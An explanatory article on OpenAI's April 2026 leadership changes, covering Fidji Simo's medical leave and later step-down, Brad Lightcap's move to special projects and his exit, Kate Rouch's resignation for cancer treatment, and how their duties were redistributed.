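# The OpenAI executive reshuffle of April 2026: Fidji Simo, Brad Lightcap and Kate Rouch

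## Who ran OpenAI before April 2026?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 3 April 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran its products and business, told staff in a memo that she was taking several weeks of medical leave. She also announced that Brad Lightcap would move from chief operating officer to a job on special projects. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down to recover from cancer. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would take over products, and three other executives would split the business side.

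Fidji Simo's leave changed so many other executives' roles because her own job was so large. Sam Altman was chief executive throughout, but since August 2025 he had focused mainly on research and computing power and left nearly everything else to Simo. Fortune (2026) reported that she oversaw more than half of OpenAI's workforce.

### Simo's arrival

Simo, who is French, ran the Facebook app at Meta from 2019 to 2021, then became chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and took it public two years later. She joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, before she worked at the company, according to The Key Executives.

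Simo started at OpenAI more than three months after her hiring was announced. Altman announced the appointment on 7 May 2025, in a staff message that OpenAI (2025) published the same day. He had planned to wait a few weeks, but the news leaked, and he said only that she would join later in the year. At the end of May, Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart had named Chris Rogers to succeed her from 15 August. On 21 July Simo (2025) wrote in *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* that she would join "in a few weeks". Instacart's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), a securities filing of 15 August, reported her resignation as chief executive, though she stayed on as chair of its board. She started at OpenAI on 18 August, the date given by Field (2025) in *Instacart's former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk*, and had been in the job for about seven and a half months when she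 went on leave.

### What Altman kept

In a message of 7 May, Altman split OpenAI into three parts: Research, Compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and Applications. He made Simo CEO of Applications, a new division built mostly from existing business and operational teams. Kahn (2025) wrote in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* that it would hold all of the company's products and business operations. Research, Compute and the Safety Systems team continued to report to Altman, and Simo also reported to him.

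Altman said he handed over so much because of OpenAI's scale. It had begun as a research lab and had since also become a product company with hundreds of millions of users and a builder of infrastructure, and he thought each of these could be a large company on its own. "I can't run four companies," he told reporters at a dinner that August, according to *The power shift inside OpenAI*, which Alex Heath wrote for The Verge at the end of Simo's first week. The fourth was the newer ventures, such as robots and devices. Heath thought Altman did not want the work of running a big technology company and was happier raising money for data centres. Simo similarly told Schiffer (2025), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful*, that Altman wanted to focus on research and compute, and that she was trying to free up his time.

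Altman remained chief executive of the whole company and had told staff that he would stay close to key decisions in Simo's area. Schiffer's joke in Wired that OpenAI now had two CEOs was fair about the workload but slightly overstated Simo's authority. When Schiffer asked whether she would ever take the top job, Simo said that she could not do what Altman did and that there was a decade or more of work in her own area.

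The reporting lines took a while to settle. In August, Heath expected Simo to oversee Lightcap, the finance chief Sarah Friar, the product chief Kevin Weil, the engineering head Srinivas Narayanan, and the leaders of marketing, policy, legal and human resources. He expected Altman to keep overseeing Brockman, the two heads of research (Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki), and the leaders of consumer hardware and safety. Heath also warned that Simo's team would be hard to manage, since some of its members were close to Altman and others had been chief executives.

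Part of that list was out of date within two weeks. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which makes software for testing product changes, for $1.1 billion. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, would join as chief technology officer of Applications, reporting to Simo and running engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's AI agent for writing software. Field reported in *OpenAI starts building out its app team* that Weil had moved to the research side. His product team, including Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, now reported directly to Simo. Narayanan took charge of applications for business customers, under Lightcap.

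### From Applications to AGI Deployment

OpenAI renamed Simo's division shortly before she left it. In December 2025 the company still called her CEO of Applications. In March 2026 Altman told staff in a memo that her organisation would become AGI Deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which drew on reporting by The Information. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

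OpenAI probably changed the division's name from "Applications" to "AGI Deployment" because Altman thinks AGI is close and wants staff to see the company's products as the way it will reach people. He also told staff that the company had finished the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. He expected to have a very strong model within weeks, one that could speed up the economy, and wrote that things were moving faster than many at OpenAI had expected. This explanation for the name is an inference from the timing, and OpenAI may also have chosen it because it sounds grander.

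The same memo narrowed Altman's own job. The Information reported that he gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. Ten months earlier, he had named Safety Systems as one of three areas that would get more of his attention.

Simo's duties seem to have stayed the same. She had held the new title for about a month at most when she went on leave, and Fortune was still using her old title, CEO of Applications, in August 2026.

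### What Simo had overseen by April

In *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight*, Hinchliffe (2026) credited Simo with advertising in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health, the super app and the purchase of the talk show TBPN.

Advertising was probably the most important of these for a company losing billions of dollars a year. Simo knew the business from Facebook, and Heath had counted that among her qualifications. She was careful about it in public, telling Schiffer late in 2025 that OpenAI was not yet at the point of recommending paid products to people who asked ChatGPT for shopping advice, and that any advertising would have to follow a very different model from earlier ones. She argued that people often dislike the use of their data behind advertisements more than the advertisements themselves. ChatGPT carried advertising by April 2026.

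ChatGPT Health was closer to Simo's interests. In her July 2025 post, she said she was most excited about AI in health care, and described how, as a patient with a chronic illness, she had ended up relaying findings from one specialist to the next.

Simo left somebody else to finish the super app, her largest piece of outstanding product work, which OpenAI planned as a single desktop program combining ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser. She had announced the TBPN deal on 2 April, the day before the April memo and only weeks after telling staff not to be "distracted by side quests".

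She told Schiffer that her first two initiatives were mental health and jobs. On mental health, OpenAI introduced parental controls and worked to reduce ChatGPT's bad responses to people in acute distress, a sizeable problem because 800 million people were using the product each week. On jobs, it launched a scheme to certify 10 million workers in using AI, along with a marketplace to match them with employers. She also oversaw the launch of Pulse, which gives users a personal briefing based on their calendar and past chats. She did much of this from her home in Los Angeles because a relapse of her illness made standing for long periods risky.

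It is hard to say how much of this was Simo's own doing, because large teams built these products and she inherited work that others had begun before she arrived in August. The list is better evidence of how much of OpenAI depended on her decisions than of how good those decisions were.

### Lightcap and the operating job

A chief operating officer runs a company day to day so that the chief executive can focus on other things. The rest of the job depends heavily on what the chief executive prefers not to do. Nusca (2025), in *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap*, placed Lightcap in a Silicon Valley tradition of deputies to visionary founders, alongside Sheryl Sandberg under Mark Zuckerberg and Tim Cook under Steve Jobs.

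Lightcap had been at OpenAI far longer than Simo. After Duke University, he spent about 18 months as an investment banking analyst at JPMorgan, then worked in finance at Dropbox and at an investment arm of Y Combinator, the startup incubator, where he got to know Altman. He joined OpenAI in 2018 as chief financial officer, when it was, in his words, a "sleepy nonprofit". By his own account, he set up its first finance, legal, human resources, corporate security, sales and partnerships teams (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*).

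Lightcap became chief operating officer in 2022, according to Nusca and Forlini; Fortune (2025) gives the month as May. The Milken Institute's *Brad Lightcap* profile lists him in the post for its 2023 conference. When OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days in November 2023, Lightcap wrote to the staff to try to keep them from leaving. According to eFinancialCareers (2023), he suggested in the memo that the news had surprised him as much as anyone.

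Lightcap's job was broadest after 24 March 2025. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman put him in charge of business and day-to-day operations, including strategy, key partnerships and infrastructure. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) also listed international expansion and the dealings with Microsoft and Apple among his duties. Nusca wondered in print whether Lightcap might be OpenAI's next chief executive.

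Six weeks later Altman announced Simo's appointment, and her division took in most of what he had just given to Lightcap. Sources disagree on whether Lightcap then reported to her. Heath thought he would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) wrote that in his new job he would "report directly" to Altman, which suggests that he had not done so before. But Forlini wrote that he "still" reported to Altman after the April change. It is more likely that he had reported to Simo, since she told staff about his new job, and a person's boss normally announces such a move.

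### Sales, marketing and the rest of the bench

On 9 December 2025, OpenAI appointed its first chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. A chief revenue officer is responsible for sales and usually for keeping existing customers. Dresser was chief executive of the workplace messaging company Slack, and had earlier spent more than a decade running sales teams at its parent company, Salesforce. OpenAI (2025) said she would oversee global revenue strategy, covering business customers and their success with the product.

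This overlapped with Lightcap's job. Altman had hired him to build up sales to companies, and sales had been part of his duties as operating chief for years. Dresser therefore took over part of his work, though eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Former Slack CEO* (2025) reported that she answered directly to him. From December, OpenAI had two senior executives working on sales to businesses, with Simo probably above both.

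Rouch was OpenAI's first chief marketing officer, the executive in charge of a company's advertising and brand. She joined in December 2024 from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, where she had overseen Super Bowl advertisements, and before that she had spent more than 11 years at Meta, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI hires first marketing chief from Coinbase*. Her job was to market ChatGPT to consumers and companies and to explain OpenAI's mission. She too reported to Lightcap when she started, according to Adweek's *OpenAI Finds Its First CMO In Ex-Coinbase Marketing Chief Kate Rouch* (2024).

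Sarah Friar had been chief financial officer since June 2024. Her main task was finding enough money to pay for research. Jason Kwon was chief strategy officer, the executive who works on a company's long-term direction.

Brockman, the president, had founded OpenAI with Altman and others. Heath wrote that he oversaw the growth of the company's computing capacity, including the data-centre project Stargate, but according to an organisation chart that The Information updated in November 2025, he spent most of his time writing code. Both accounts placed him under Altman, on the research and computing side of the company.

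## What did the April memo change?

Simo sent the April memo on a Friday, while OpenAI's staff were on a break. The Information reported it first. Axios and Bloomberg also saw copies, and Bloomberg had published its story by 12:15 p.m. San Francisco time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Operations Chief Changes Jobs Amid IPO Preparations* says the Financial Times cited an internal memo the same day. The Verge printed the full text, a little over 500 words, in Field's *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence*.

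Simo began the memo with Lightcap's new job, went on to Rouch, and ended with her own leave, which she called "a personal update". Field's headline was about the leave. Simo presented all of it as news about AGI Deployment, her division.

Some of these changes were permanent. Lightcap gave up the operating job, Dresser took over most of it, and Rouch gave up marketing. The cover for Simo's own work was meant to last only until she came back. "While I'm out," she wrote, Brockman would handle product, and Kwon, Friar and Dresser would look after the business side. If she had returned in May, she would presumably have taken product back from Brockman, but the company would still have had no chief operating officer and a stand-in running its marketing.

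### Who took over each duty

Simo split up Lightcap's old job. Lightcap kept the complex deals and investments, which became his only work. These included DeployCo, OpenAI's planned venture with private equity firms to install its technology inside businesses. Work with governments went to Kwon's strategy organisation. Everything else went to Dresser, who remained chief revenue officer, according to Axios.

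This was a big promotion for Dresser after four months at OpenAI, even though her title stayed the same. Simo told staff that Dresser would lead "all of our commercial teams" and congratulated her on a "new role" without naming it.

Simo also did not list Lightcap's remaining duties. They had included infrastructure in 2025, but Dresser probably did not inherit that. Brockman already ran what OpenAI called its scaling organisation, and The AI Daily Brief reported that Altman had added the security team to it in March. Brockman therefore took on product within weeks of taking on security.

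Gary Briggs, a former chief marketing officer of Meta, temporarily took over marketing from Rouch. He had already covered for her during an earlier leave, Axios reported. Briggs would report to Kwon, and the two would look for a permanent successor with Rouch's help.

| Duty | Who held it before | Who held it after | That person's boss after 3 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and the super app | Simo | Brockman, during Simo's leave | Altman, going by reports from 2025 |
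| Sales | Dresser, under Lightcap | Dresser | Simo |
| The rest of the operating chief's commercial work | Lightcap | Dresser | Simo |
| Government work and OpenAI for Countries | Lightcap | Kwon | Unclear |
| Marketing | Rouch | Briggs, until OpenAI hired a successor | Kwon |
| Complex deals and investments, including DeployCo | Lightcap | Lightcap | Altman |

The last column is the least certain. Simo named a boss for Lightcap, Dresser and Briggs, but not for Brockman or Kwon.

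The memo also adds some support to the view that Lightcap had worked for Simo, because she had his replacement report directly to her. In the week Simo was appointed, SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Lightcap, Friar and Weil would all report to her.

### Three deals, before and after

The April memo took Lightcap out of the chain of approval between Dresser and Simo. Suppose that in March 2026 an insurance company asks for ChatGPT licences for 10,000 employees. Dresser's sales teams handle the request. If the insurer wants unusual terms that Dresser cannot approve alone, she takes them to Lightcap, who can take them to Simo. A month later the insurer still deals with Dresser's teams and notices no difference, but Dresser now makes the decisions that Lightcap used to make, and Simo, who is above her, is on medical leave.

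From 3 April, questions about OpenAI for Countries that were too big for its head, George Osborne, went to Kwon instead of Lightcap. The programme forms partnerships with national governments to help with work such as building data centres and bringing AI into schools. Reuters described it as an overseas expansion of the $500 billion Stargate project. Osborne, the British finance minister from 2010 to 2016, had run it since January. Lightcap had announced his appointment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025), and said that governments needed help seeing how AI fitted into their economic plans and public services.

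Simo did not explain why she kept this work away from Dresser. One plausible reason is that agreements with states involve regulation and foreign policy as well as sales, and Dresser's background was in selling software to companies. Another is that Dresser was already taking over most of a second executive's job, and this work would have been a lot to add.

Lightcap handled joint venture negotiations with private equity firms both before and after the memo. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* named TPG, Brookfield Asset Management and Bain Capital as the most notable firms involved. The memo changed whom Lightcap reported to, and he now answered directly to Altman. This probably made him more useful to the firms, because Altman could commit OpenAI to a large deal.

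Of these three outside parties, only the government got a new senior executive to deal with. At least on paper, the memo changed OpenAI's internal lines of authority much more than its dealings with customers.

Simo's memo also left an overlap between the examples unresolved. Private equity firms buy and run other companies, and such a venture appealed to OpenAI partly because those companies might become large customers. If one of the firms owned the insurer, Lightcap and Dresser would both have had a claim on the sale. Under the old arrangement, Lightcap could have decided the matter himself because he ran both sales and deals. After 3 April, he and Dresser had different bosses, and Altman was the lowest-ranking person above both.

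### What Simo left open

The memo left a gap in Dresser's reporting line. Simo wrote that Dresser would report directly to her, but later in the memo she announced that she was going on leave. She named nobody to supervise Dresser in the meantime. Altman is the most likely person to have done so, since he was Simo's boss, but this is a guess, and staff couldn't have known from the memo either.

Simo also did not put any one person in charge of the whole business side. Kwon, Friar and Dresser would "hold down the fort", but she did not specify how they would share that responsibility. Dresser had the commercial teams, Kwon had government work and marketing, and Friar, the finance chief, got no specific new duty.

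The line between product and business was also vague. Simo did not mention advertising in the memo, for example. Deciding where advertisements appear in ChatGPT sounds like Brockman's job, and selling them sounds like Dresser's. Simo had been able to settle conflicts between product and business because she was in charge of both.

The reshuffle also left OpenAI without a chief operating officer, which Simo did not mention either. She thanked Lightcap for his work in the role, gave most of his duties to Dresser and left the title vacant. She may have thought the title was redundant, since she and then Dresser had already taken over much of the job. Or OpenAI may have wanted to see how Dresser did first, which is equally consistent with the memo.

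Simo wrote that her leave would last "the next several weeks." She could hardly have been expected to give a date when the outcome of her medical treatment was uncertain, but not having one made planning difficult. A stand-in will usually put off big decisions if he expects to hand the job back in a month, but not if he expects to keep it for a year, and Brockman had no way of telling which to expect. Three months later, Fortune reported that Simo would not return to the full-time job.

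Simo also did not tell staff whether the next permanent marketing chief would report to Kwon, as Briggs would. Rouch had reported to Lightcap when she joined, and Dresser now had his old duties, so there was a case for eventually putting marketing under Dresser.

### OpenAI's statement

Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Field that the company had "a strong leadership team" and could carry on "with continuity and momentum". She listed its priorities as frontier research, a user base of nearly 1 billion people, and business use of its technology.

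This was true of research, which had never been part of Simo's job. It was mostly true of business customers, since Dresser already ran sales and Lightcap was still at the company if she needed him. It was less convincing for ChatGPT's users, because the person responsible for the product was going away and her replacement had until then worked mainly on computing power and code. Hinchliffe also reported OpenAI's confidence in its executives, but thought the long list of people filling in for Simo showed how much the company needed her.

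Widmann did not say how long Simo would be away or whether OpenAI would appoint another operating chief. The company had other reasons to want to sound steady. Field pointed out that it had had a few bad months in public, with a controversy over its terms with the Pentagon and the end of its video generator, Sora. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, had left in January, so with Rouch gone, OpenAI had lost the heads of both communications and marketing in about three months.

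### Where the reports differ

Most outlets agreed on the outline. They disagreed on several details, and in most cases the full text is enough to settle the matter.

Rouch's case is the most confusing because news reports disagreed about whether she was taking leave or stepping down. Bloomberg's opening described two executives, Rouch and Simo, as "going on leave". A Quartz article that survives in a repost, QOSHE's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as 2 executives take medical leave*, also had her taking leave. Axios and The Verge reported that she was stepping down, which matches her own account. "I'm stepping down from my role to focus on recovery," she wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted in AdTech Today's *Kate Rouch Steps Down As OpenAI Chief Marketing Officer* (2026).

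Simo's wording probably caused the confusion about Rouch's status. She told staff that Rouch had decided to step down as marketing chief, and two sentences later referred to the help Rouch would give "while she's on leave". Both can be true, because Rouch resigned from the post, which OpenAI set out to fill permanently, but seems to have remained an employee on leave who might come back to a smaller job. Simo wrote that Rouch "plans to return", while Axios described her return as a hope.

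Reports also differed on Simo's title. The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* called AGI Deployment a new division, but it was Applications renamed. Business Chief and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Restructures Top Team Ahead Of IPO, CMO To Step Down* made the worse mistake of putting her in charge of AGI "development". A reader would conclude that OpenAI had lost the person building its most advanced models, but those researchers worked for Altman.

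Reporters also differed on how much of Lightcap's work Dresser took over. Bloomberg, in a story reprinted in TelecomLive's *Big shakeup at OpenAI*, said "some of" his duties, Field wrote "much of" his work, and Axios "most of" his responsibilities. Axios was closest, since Simo gave Dresser all of Lightcap's scope except government work, though Lightcap also kept the complex deals.

Outlook Business wrote that Dresser would "continue" to report to Simo. That is probably wrong, since Dresser started out under Lightcap, unless OpenAI had quietly changed her reporting line between December and April. Simo also said she looked forward to working "even more closely" with Dresser, which suggests that the direct reporting line was new.

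Business Chief made a more consequential mistake about the joint venture, calling it a "US$10bn-funded venture" when Axios had reported a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. A pre-money valuation is what investors agree a business is worth before they invest, so it doesn't show how much money the venture raised. If investors put $1 billion into a venture with a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, it is worth $11 billion afterwards and they own about 9% of it.

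It is unclear from the memo's full text whether Lightcap chose to move. Simo wrote that he "has decided to transition into a new role". Four months later, Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) said that OpenAI had "moved" him out of the operating job. Memos of this kind nearly always describe a change as the executive's own decision, so Simo's phrase is weak evidence that it was. The Axios wording is not much stronger evidence that it wasn't, because it is a passing remark in a story about somebody else. The article also described Dresser as filling in for both Lightcap and Simo, which is more than the memo gave her, because product, the largest part of Simo's job, had gone to Brockman.

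## Why did Simo and Rouch step back, and did they return?

Simo and Rouch both stepped back because they were ill, and neither has returned to her old job. Simo has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), and in July 2026 she gave up her full-time post to become a part-time adviser. Rouch resigned to recover from breast cancer. She hoped to come back to OpenAI in a smaller role, but it is unclear whether she has.

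### Simo's illness

Postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS) is a disorder of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat, blood pressure and other involuntary functions. Doctors usually diagnose it in an adult whose heart speeds up by at least 30 beats a minute within ten minutes of standing, without a large fall in blood pressure. POTS also causes dizziness, fatigue, headaches and brain fog, and has no cure (Forlini, 2026, *Former OpenAI exec Fidji Simo discusses her battle with POTS*). Many people manage the condition, but flare-ups can be debilitating (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*).

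Simo was diagnosed in 2019, while she worked at Facebook, according to Quartz (2026). In a July 2026 statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*, she said the company offered her a full year of medical leave two years after she fell ill. She refused immediately, although Mark Zuckerberg urged her to "play the long game", and she said she wished she had listened. Going by her dates, the offer came in about 2021, the year she left to run Instacart.

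Simo had a relapse a few weeks before she started at OpenAI in August 2025, according to *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026). In the April memo, she told staff that she had put off medical tests and new therapies for her entire time at the company so as not to miss a day of work. She first took time off two weeks before the staff break, for tests, and then decided she had "pushed a little too far" and needed to try new treatments.

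Simo's relapse began before she started her job at OpenAI, and she did not blame the company for it. She said only that she had delayed care to keep working. Only her doctors could judge whether earlier treatment would have prevented her leave.

In April she expected to return. She called the timing "maddening" because of the work OpenAI had planned, and told staff she could not wait to be back soon.

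Simo's illness was public before the memo. She had written about her diagnosis on LinkedIn in 2025, as Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) noted, and Axios amended its April story to make clear that she had been open about it since before she joined OpenAI. TheWrap's remark in July that she had not clarified what she was battling is misleading, since she had named POTS to her staff three months earlier.

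### The July announcement

On 9 July Simo announced on X that she would not return to her full-time job. She wrote that during three months of leave it had become clear that recovery would take longer and be more complicated than she had expected, and that she needed to concentrate on it fully. Doctors, friends and colleagues had been telling her for years to slow down.

Most of the statement explained why she had found that so hard. She grew up in Sète, a port in southern France. Her family was a fishing family, according to eNCA's *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026). She had learned to treat opportunities as precious and to grab them, and by 40 she had done more than she had dreamed of as a child. She felt her whole career had been leading to the OpenAI job. She had since come to think that a career lasting decades takes more than "grit and endurance", and that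 stopping can be harder than carrying on.

Altman replied on X that he was "really sad about this" and grateful for Simo's work and friendship. He wished her a speedy recovery and ended with "this sucks". Simo thanked him, Brockman and the board for finding a way for her to keep contributing without hurting her chances of getting better. Brockman, Friar and Kwon divided her duties.

Simo's advisory role seems to be informal but real. In early August, in her first interview since giving up her post, she told Forlini that she was still in a Slack channel with OpenAI's leaders and regularly talked to Altman and Brockman there. She also said she was "physically the worst I've ever been" and that her main focus was recovery and constant medical appointments. Ten days later, Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, still listed her as an adviser. Simo has given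 no date for a return to full-time work.

### Her work on chronic illness

Simo began working on illnesses like hers well before she joined OpenAI. In 2021 she launched the Metrodora Institute to bring together the different kinds of care that patients with neuroimmune disorders need. These disorders seem to involve both the nervous and immune systems, and many patients are women. The institute closed shortly before she started at OpenAI, but its nonprofit arm continued and is now called the Complex Disorders Alliance.

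In an August post, the Complex Disorders Alliance (2026) used Simo's resignation to draw attention to how often chronic illness pushes people out of work. It wrote that 72% of people with POTS have had to modify their jobs, and that 63% of people with myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), are unable to work. An advocacy group has an incentive to choose striking numbers, but if these are roughly right, most people with POTS keep some kind of job by changing it. Simo similarly moved from running a division to advising part-time.

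Her other project is ChronicleBio, a company she founded with Rohit Gupta and Rishi Reddy. It collects blood from people with chronic diseases and uses AI to look for biological subtypes within each diagnosis. Simo argued to Forlini that promising drugs fail in trials because companies give them to everyone with the same diagnosis. She suggested that POTS might be five diseases, and that a drug might treat only one of them.

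Suppose a company tests such a drug on 100 people with POTS, 20 of whom have the subtype it treats. If half of those 20 improve and nobody else does, the overall improvement rate is only 10%, and the company may well attribute that to chance and drop the drug. If it could have identified that subtype beforehand and enrolled only those patients, half would have improved.

This is a plausible account of why some trials fail, but ChronicleBio hasn't yet shown that its subtypes are the right ones. By August it had drawn blood from 709 patients, stored more than 3,500 tubes and raised $15 million. Forlini's comparison of its 153 terabytes of data with the 45 terabytes used to train an early OpenAI model doesn't mean much, because biological measurements take up far more space than text. The number of patients matters more. In November ChronicleBio (2026) announced that it had identified 14 subtypes.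 If it used about as many patients as it had in August, each subtype would average around 50 people, and patterns found in groups that small often don't show up in new patients.

In the same announcement, ChronicleBio said it plans a first test with Prolong Pharmaceuticals of an oxygen-delivering drug on at least 40 people with ME/CFS, chosen partly by subtype. It expects to treat the first of them in mid-2027. In early December, it announced a partnership with RTHM, a care company with more than 20,000 patients, to offer those patients blood tests at home (Chronicle Bio, 2026). Gupta, the chief executive, spoke for the company both times, so ChronicleBio's progress is not evidence that Simo's own health has improved.

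### Rouch's cancer and resignation

Rouch started as OpenAI's chief marketing officer on 9 December 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Coinbase Marketing Chief Kate Rouch as First CMO*. Within weeks she learned that she had invasive breast cancer.

Rouch had chemotherapy at the University of California, San Francisco, for about five months while running OpenAI's marketing. She disclosed this in a June 2025 LinkedIn post, which Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI's marketing head takes leave to undergo breast cancer treatment*. She called it the hardest period of her life and the lives of her husband and their two young children. She said her prognosis was "excellent" and that she would take three months off for treatment. Gary Briggs stood in for her. If her leave went as planned, she was still away when Simo arrived that August.

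Rouch went back to work afterwards, then resigned in April 2026. "You can't outwork your body," she wrote in a LinkedIn post that AdTech Today reproduced. She said she had tried to lead while going through treatment because she loved the job and the team, but she had reached her limit.

She described the cancer in that post as "late-stage", a term that does not appear in Wiggers' report of the year before. She was describing her original diagnosis, though, so the wording does not mean that her illness had got worse. Hinchliffe wrote in April that Rouch was diagnosed shortly before she started the job, but Rouch herself said in 2025 that it was a few weeks after.

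Business Chief quoted Rouch as hoping to return "in a different role in the future if my health allows". Hinchliffe reported that the role would be narrower. In mid-August, Hinchliffe still listed Rouch among the executives who had left their roles and mentioned no return. Rouch may have quietly rejoined since then, but she has not resumed running all of marketing, because OpenAI has split that job.

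### Who runs marketing now?

Briggs took over again in April, but within two months OpenAI had filled part of the job permanently. Colin Fleming became chief marketing officer for business, as AdTech Today's *OpenAI Appoints Colin Fleming as Chief Marketing Officer, Business* (2026) reported on 29 May. He had spent the previous two years as marketing chief of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal work, and more than 13 years before that at Salesforce.

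Fleming's task is to sell OpenAI's research and products to businesses, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026). His experience marketing software to large companies suited the job as OpenAI defined it. Dresser, who then ran sales, had also come from Salesforce.

But Rouch had also marketed ChatGPT to ordinary users, and it is not publicly known who does that now. Briggs is the most likely person to have kept consumer marketing after Fleming arrived, since he was already running the whole department on an interim basis, but this is a guess.

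In November, OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, to lead communications, a post that had been empty for ten months and that she had turned down in the spring (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). Communications chiefs deal mainly with the press and a company's reputation. Some also run marketing, but her title alone does not show that she does, so her appointment does not settle the question.

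### Overwork and senior women's health

Simo and Rouch had each kept a demanding job while seriously ill, and both said publicly that they had pushed themselves too hard. Neither accused OpenAI of making her do so, which makes their cases hard to use as evidence against the company's working culture. However, people who hope to keep working for an employer do not usually criticise it in public.

In posts on X after the April memo, Simo wrote that if any good could come of having her health "exposed to the world", it would be more awareness of conditions like POTS. She said she had needed medical leave despite having plenty of money and support, and that patients could not wait for AI to speed up the search for cures.

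Most of the wider commentary came from Hinchliffe, who edits Fortune's coverage of powerful women. In April she called it a sad coincidence that two executives had faced serious illness so close to starting such important jobs. She also said that both had shared more than they needed to, which she thought female executives often do.

By July, Hinchliffe (2026) went much further, arguing in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* that Simo's exit showed how weak women's hold on power still is. Part of her argument was that women are more likely to get illnesses such as POTS, and that these illnesses keep them out of senior jobs when research and treatment are poor. She took this point from the philanthropist Melinda French Gates, who funds research into women's health and had told her in May that losing both Simo and Rouch from the top of technology was "tragic".

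The medical argument applies fairly well to Simo, because her illness has no cure and she spent years trying to fix the shortage of research. It is weaker for Rouch, since breast cancer is among the most heavily researched cancers. She had a good prognosis and treatment at a leading hospital, but still could not do the job and recover at the same time.

Hinchliffe's other argument, which she took from Jane Stevenson of the recruitment firm Korn Ferry, was about how few women hold top jobs. Stevenson had been discussing Marianne Lake, who had recently left JPMorgan and the race to run it. Stevenson said men lose such contests all the time, but a woman's loss matters more because there are so few other women. If two of a company's ten top executives are women, one woman's departure halves the number of women, while one man's departure removes an eighth of the men. This seems right whatever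 the reason for the departure.

Hinchliffe's conclusion goes further than either argument. She wrote that Simo would have had the support to stay in a world built to keep women in power. But by Simo's own account, Facebook offered her a year off, which she refused, and OpenAI gave her leave and then a part-time role. Hinchliffe answered that top jobs for women are so rare that Simo had good reason to fear stepping away, and that a man might have felt surer of getting his job back. That may be true, but Simo traced her reluctance to growing up in a small town, Sète, and believing that chances were precious. A man from the same town could just as easily have been reluctant for that reason.

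Hinchliffe returned to the subject on 13 August, when news broke that Dresser was leaving too. Of the four senior women OpenAI had hired over about two years (Simo, Friar, Rouch and Dresser), only Friar was still in her original role, and men had succeeded the other three. Hinchliffe acknowledged that two of the three had left because of their health, which was outside OpenAI's control, and that Lightcap was leaving as well. Excluding the two health-related departures, only Dresser's might reflect how OpenAI treats senior women, and one case is too few to judge by.

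## What was Lightcap's special projects job, and why did he leave?

Lightcap handled OpenAI's most complicated deals, especially DeployCo, its venture with private equity firms. On 11 August 2026, after a little over four months in the job, he announced that he was leaving to start something new, but didn't say what. He described the exit as friendly. But he had already lost most of his authority in April, and DeployCo had launched in May, so he had less reason to stay than a year earlier.

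### What the job involved

Simo described Lightcap's new job only briefly in the April memo. "He's been our go-to for complex deals and investments across the company," she wrote, according to Axios. Axios reported her naming only one project, a possible joint venture with private equity firms, which became DeployCo. Bloomberg reported that overseeing it would be one of his main tasks.

DeployCo is the only large project that news reports tie to Lightcap's special projects job, though he may have worked on other deals. The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new* credited him with helping to absorb io, the designer Jony Ive's hardware startup, but he had welcomed io's team the year before he took the job.

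### Who put money into DeployCo?

OpenAI launched DeployCo, formally the OpenAI Deployment Company, on 11 May. Investors put in $4 billion and valued the company at $10 billion before the new money, as reported in April, and $14 billion after it, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). If outsiders supplied the whole $4 billion and bought ordinary shares, they own about 29% of the company.

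OpenAI itself contributed much less cash. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reports that it put in $500 million at the start and has an option to add another $1 billion. It also holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, so it would keep control even if its stake shrank. Its main contribution is access to its models and the people who build them. OpenAI (2026) said DeployCo's engineers would stay close to its research and product teams so they could design systems around abilities its models did not yet have.

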